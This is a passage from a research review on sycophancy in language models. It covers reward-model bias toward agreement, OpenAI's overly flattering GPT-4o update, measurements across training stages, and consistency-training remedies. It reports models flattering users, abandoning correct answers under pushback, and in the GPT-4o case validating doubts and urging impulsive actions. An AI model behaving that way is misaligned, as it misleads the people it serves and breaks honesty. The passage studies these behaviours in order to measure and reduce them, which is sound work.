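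The raters' bias need not favour one side of a debate. They may prefer a left-wing answer for a left-wing user and a right-wing answer for a right-wing user. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can then learn to reward agreement even from data that span both sides of an issue. Adding contrasting opinions wouldn't help if raters kept rewarding whichever opinion the user had expressed.

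Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on prompts with a wrong suggestion or challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

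They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising, but they didn't train a model this way. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so a developer would first have to know which beliefs are false. They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they may believe the mistakes in those prompts, but they haven't tested this.

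Evidence about the raters is mixed. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used the labels to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

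Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen answer in the same dataset was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. Some of this preference is harmless because it appears where the user is right. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

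The datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters, so comparing them doesn't establish that a more varied group of raters rewards less flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the datasets to compare the results.

They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another model as the judge. They chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and had Claude write the grading rules. One set of rules rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training on rules that emphasised a value led to 39.9% inappropriate agreement on average, compared with 36.9% for rules that emphasised its opposite. With randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A developer's grading rules can therefore introduce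 flattery even when no human rates the answers.

The best-known failure of this kind involved GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update released on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's explanation that it uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. This fits the theory, but it is the company's own diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled experiment, and it doesn't mention a narrow range of viewpoints in the training data.

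### Before and after post-training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open model families whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They used three tests:

- **Pushback** measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it.
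- **Opinion** is the test by Perez and colleagues, where 50% is neutral.
- **Social** uses requests for personal advice and averages several measures, such as whether the model validates the user's feelings and accepts the user's framing.

The table shows scores in percent, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. "Examples" is the stage in which the model learns from sample answers.

| Test and model | Pretrained | After examples | After preferences | Final |
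|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
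| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase on the social test came while the models learned from sample answers. The pretrained models agreed with users' opinions more than 70% of the time before any human had rated their answers.

This doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote many of the sample answers, so they could have passed on its effects. The three models are also small, and a high social score may partly reflect ordinary politeness.

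Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they measure two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one set of tests, the initial prompt contained a claim about the answer, while in the other the user objected after the model had answered.

For the first set, they measured how firmly a model held its answer as well as whether it changed it. A model's lead is

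log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer),

and the push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 5%, its lead is about 2.8, and a push of 2 won't change its answer. If a post-trained version gives them 99% and 0.1%, its lead is about 6.9, so even a push of 4 won't change it. The second model looks equally resistant, although the suggestion moved it twice as far.

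Every pretrained model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and generally more to a professor's than to those of a stranger who was usually wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking. A user who insisted on an answer had the strongest effect, even though insistence isn't evidence. Merely mentioning an option, without saying it was right, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that models were poor at judging users as sources. They agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and each model's rate varied by no more than 4.4% between self-described beginners and advanced users.

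The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had a different origin. When users asked "Are you sure?" without offering a reason or another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. Post-trained models gave way even more often when the follow-up named a wrong answer, switching to it on 61–100% of questions they had answered correctly.

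These results conflict with the high pushback scores that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models. A difference in method may explain the conflict. In their study, users raised up to four increasingly elaborate objections, some with justifications and citations, and another model graded free-form answers.

Neither study supports the idea that narrow data causes sycophancy. Models already adjust their answers to the user after pretraining on broad text, and later training can strengthen this tendency. But none of the work discussed in this section tests the idea directly by varying the range of viewpoints in a model's training data and then measuring sycophancy. Researchers could test it by having users with opposite politics ask the same questions of models trained on one or both sides of Chen and colleagues' partisan answers. The models trained on one side should mostly repeat the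 views they were trained on. If the model trained on both sides agreed with each user, training on contrasting views would have replaced a fixed worldview with sycophancy.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Some remedies train models on contrasting user opinions while keeping the correct answer fixed. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion of a claim is independent of whether the claim is true. For instance, one user might believe a true statement and another reject it, while the target answer stays the same. The model can't predict the target from the user's opinion, so it has to rely on the claim itself. Making these examples requires knowing which claims are true.

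Consistency training avoids that requirement by using the model's own answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe two versions. The simpler one creates a training example in three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4. The model answers B, and they record this.
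2. They write a second prompt in which the user says they like answer A, then asks the same question.
3. They fine-tune the model to give its recorded answer, B, to the second prompt.

The other version trains the model to keep its internal activations, over the text that both prompts share, close to those it had for the plain question. With this method, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted 64% of wrong suggestions, up from 49%. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well across the models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and accuracy on ordinary exam questions held up. Schuster and colleagues used much the same idea to make a model ignore repeated claims.

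The recorded answer may be wrong. If the model had wrongly answered A and a user then suggested the correct answer, B, the procedure would train the model to reject the correction.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested for this side effect by applying four kinds of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with hints such as "I believe the answer is B" placed before each question. All four reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. On Gemma, two of them cut it by at least three quarters, and the other two cut it by about half. But the models also became less likely to follow correct hints. In seven of the eight combinations of model and method, that drop was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as the drop for wrong hints.

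The training data help explain why. Only 239 of the 1,213 training questions had a correct hint, and Gemma's recorded answer disagreed with the hint on 144 of those. That left 95 examples, about 8% of the training set, in which Gemma agreed with a user who was right.

A bare hint contains no reasons, so a model can't tell from the hint alone whether to believe it. The model could still keep its answer when it is confident and give the hint more weight when it is unsure. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct came close to this in Yao and colleagues' conversations, changing nearly all of its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones. Consistency training doesn't encourage this behavior, because a model can fully meet the training goal by ignoring every hint.

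The problem probably extends beyond hints. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained only to resist persuasion became worse at accepting useful persuasion.

The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. When it came at the end of the prompt instead of before the question, the two methods that work on a model's internal activity removed less than a tenth of the problem. Gupta and colleagues then changed the method that uses recorded answers so that its training targets depended on whether each hint was right. The models still didn't learn to favour correct hints, and they mostly became less resistant to wrong ones.
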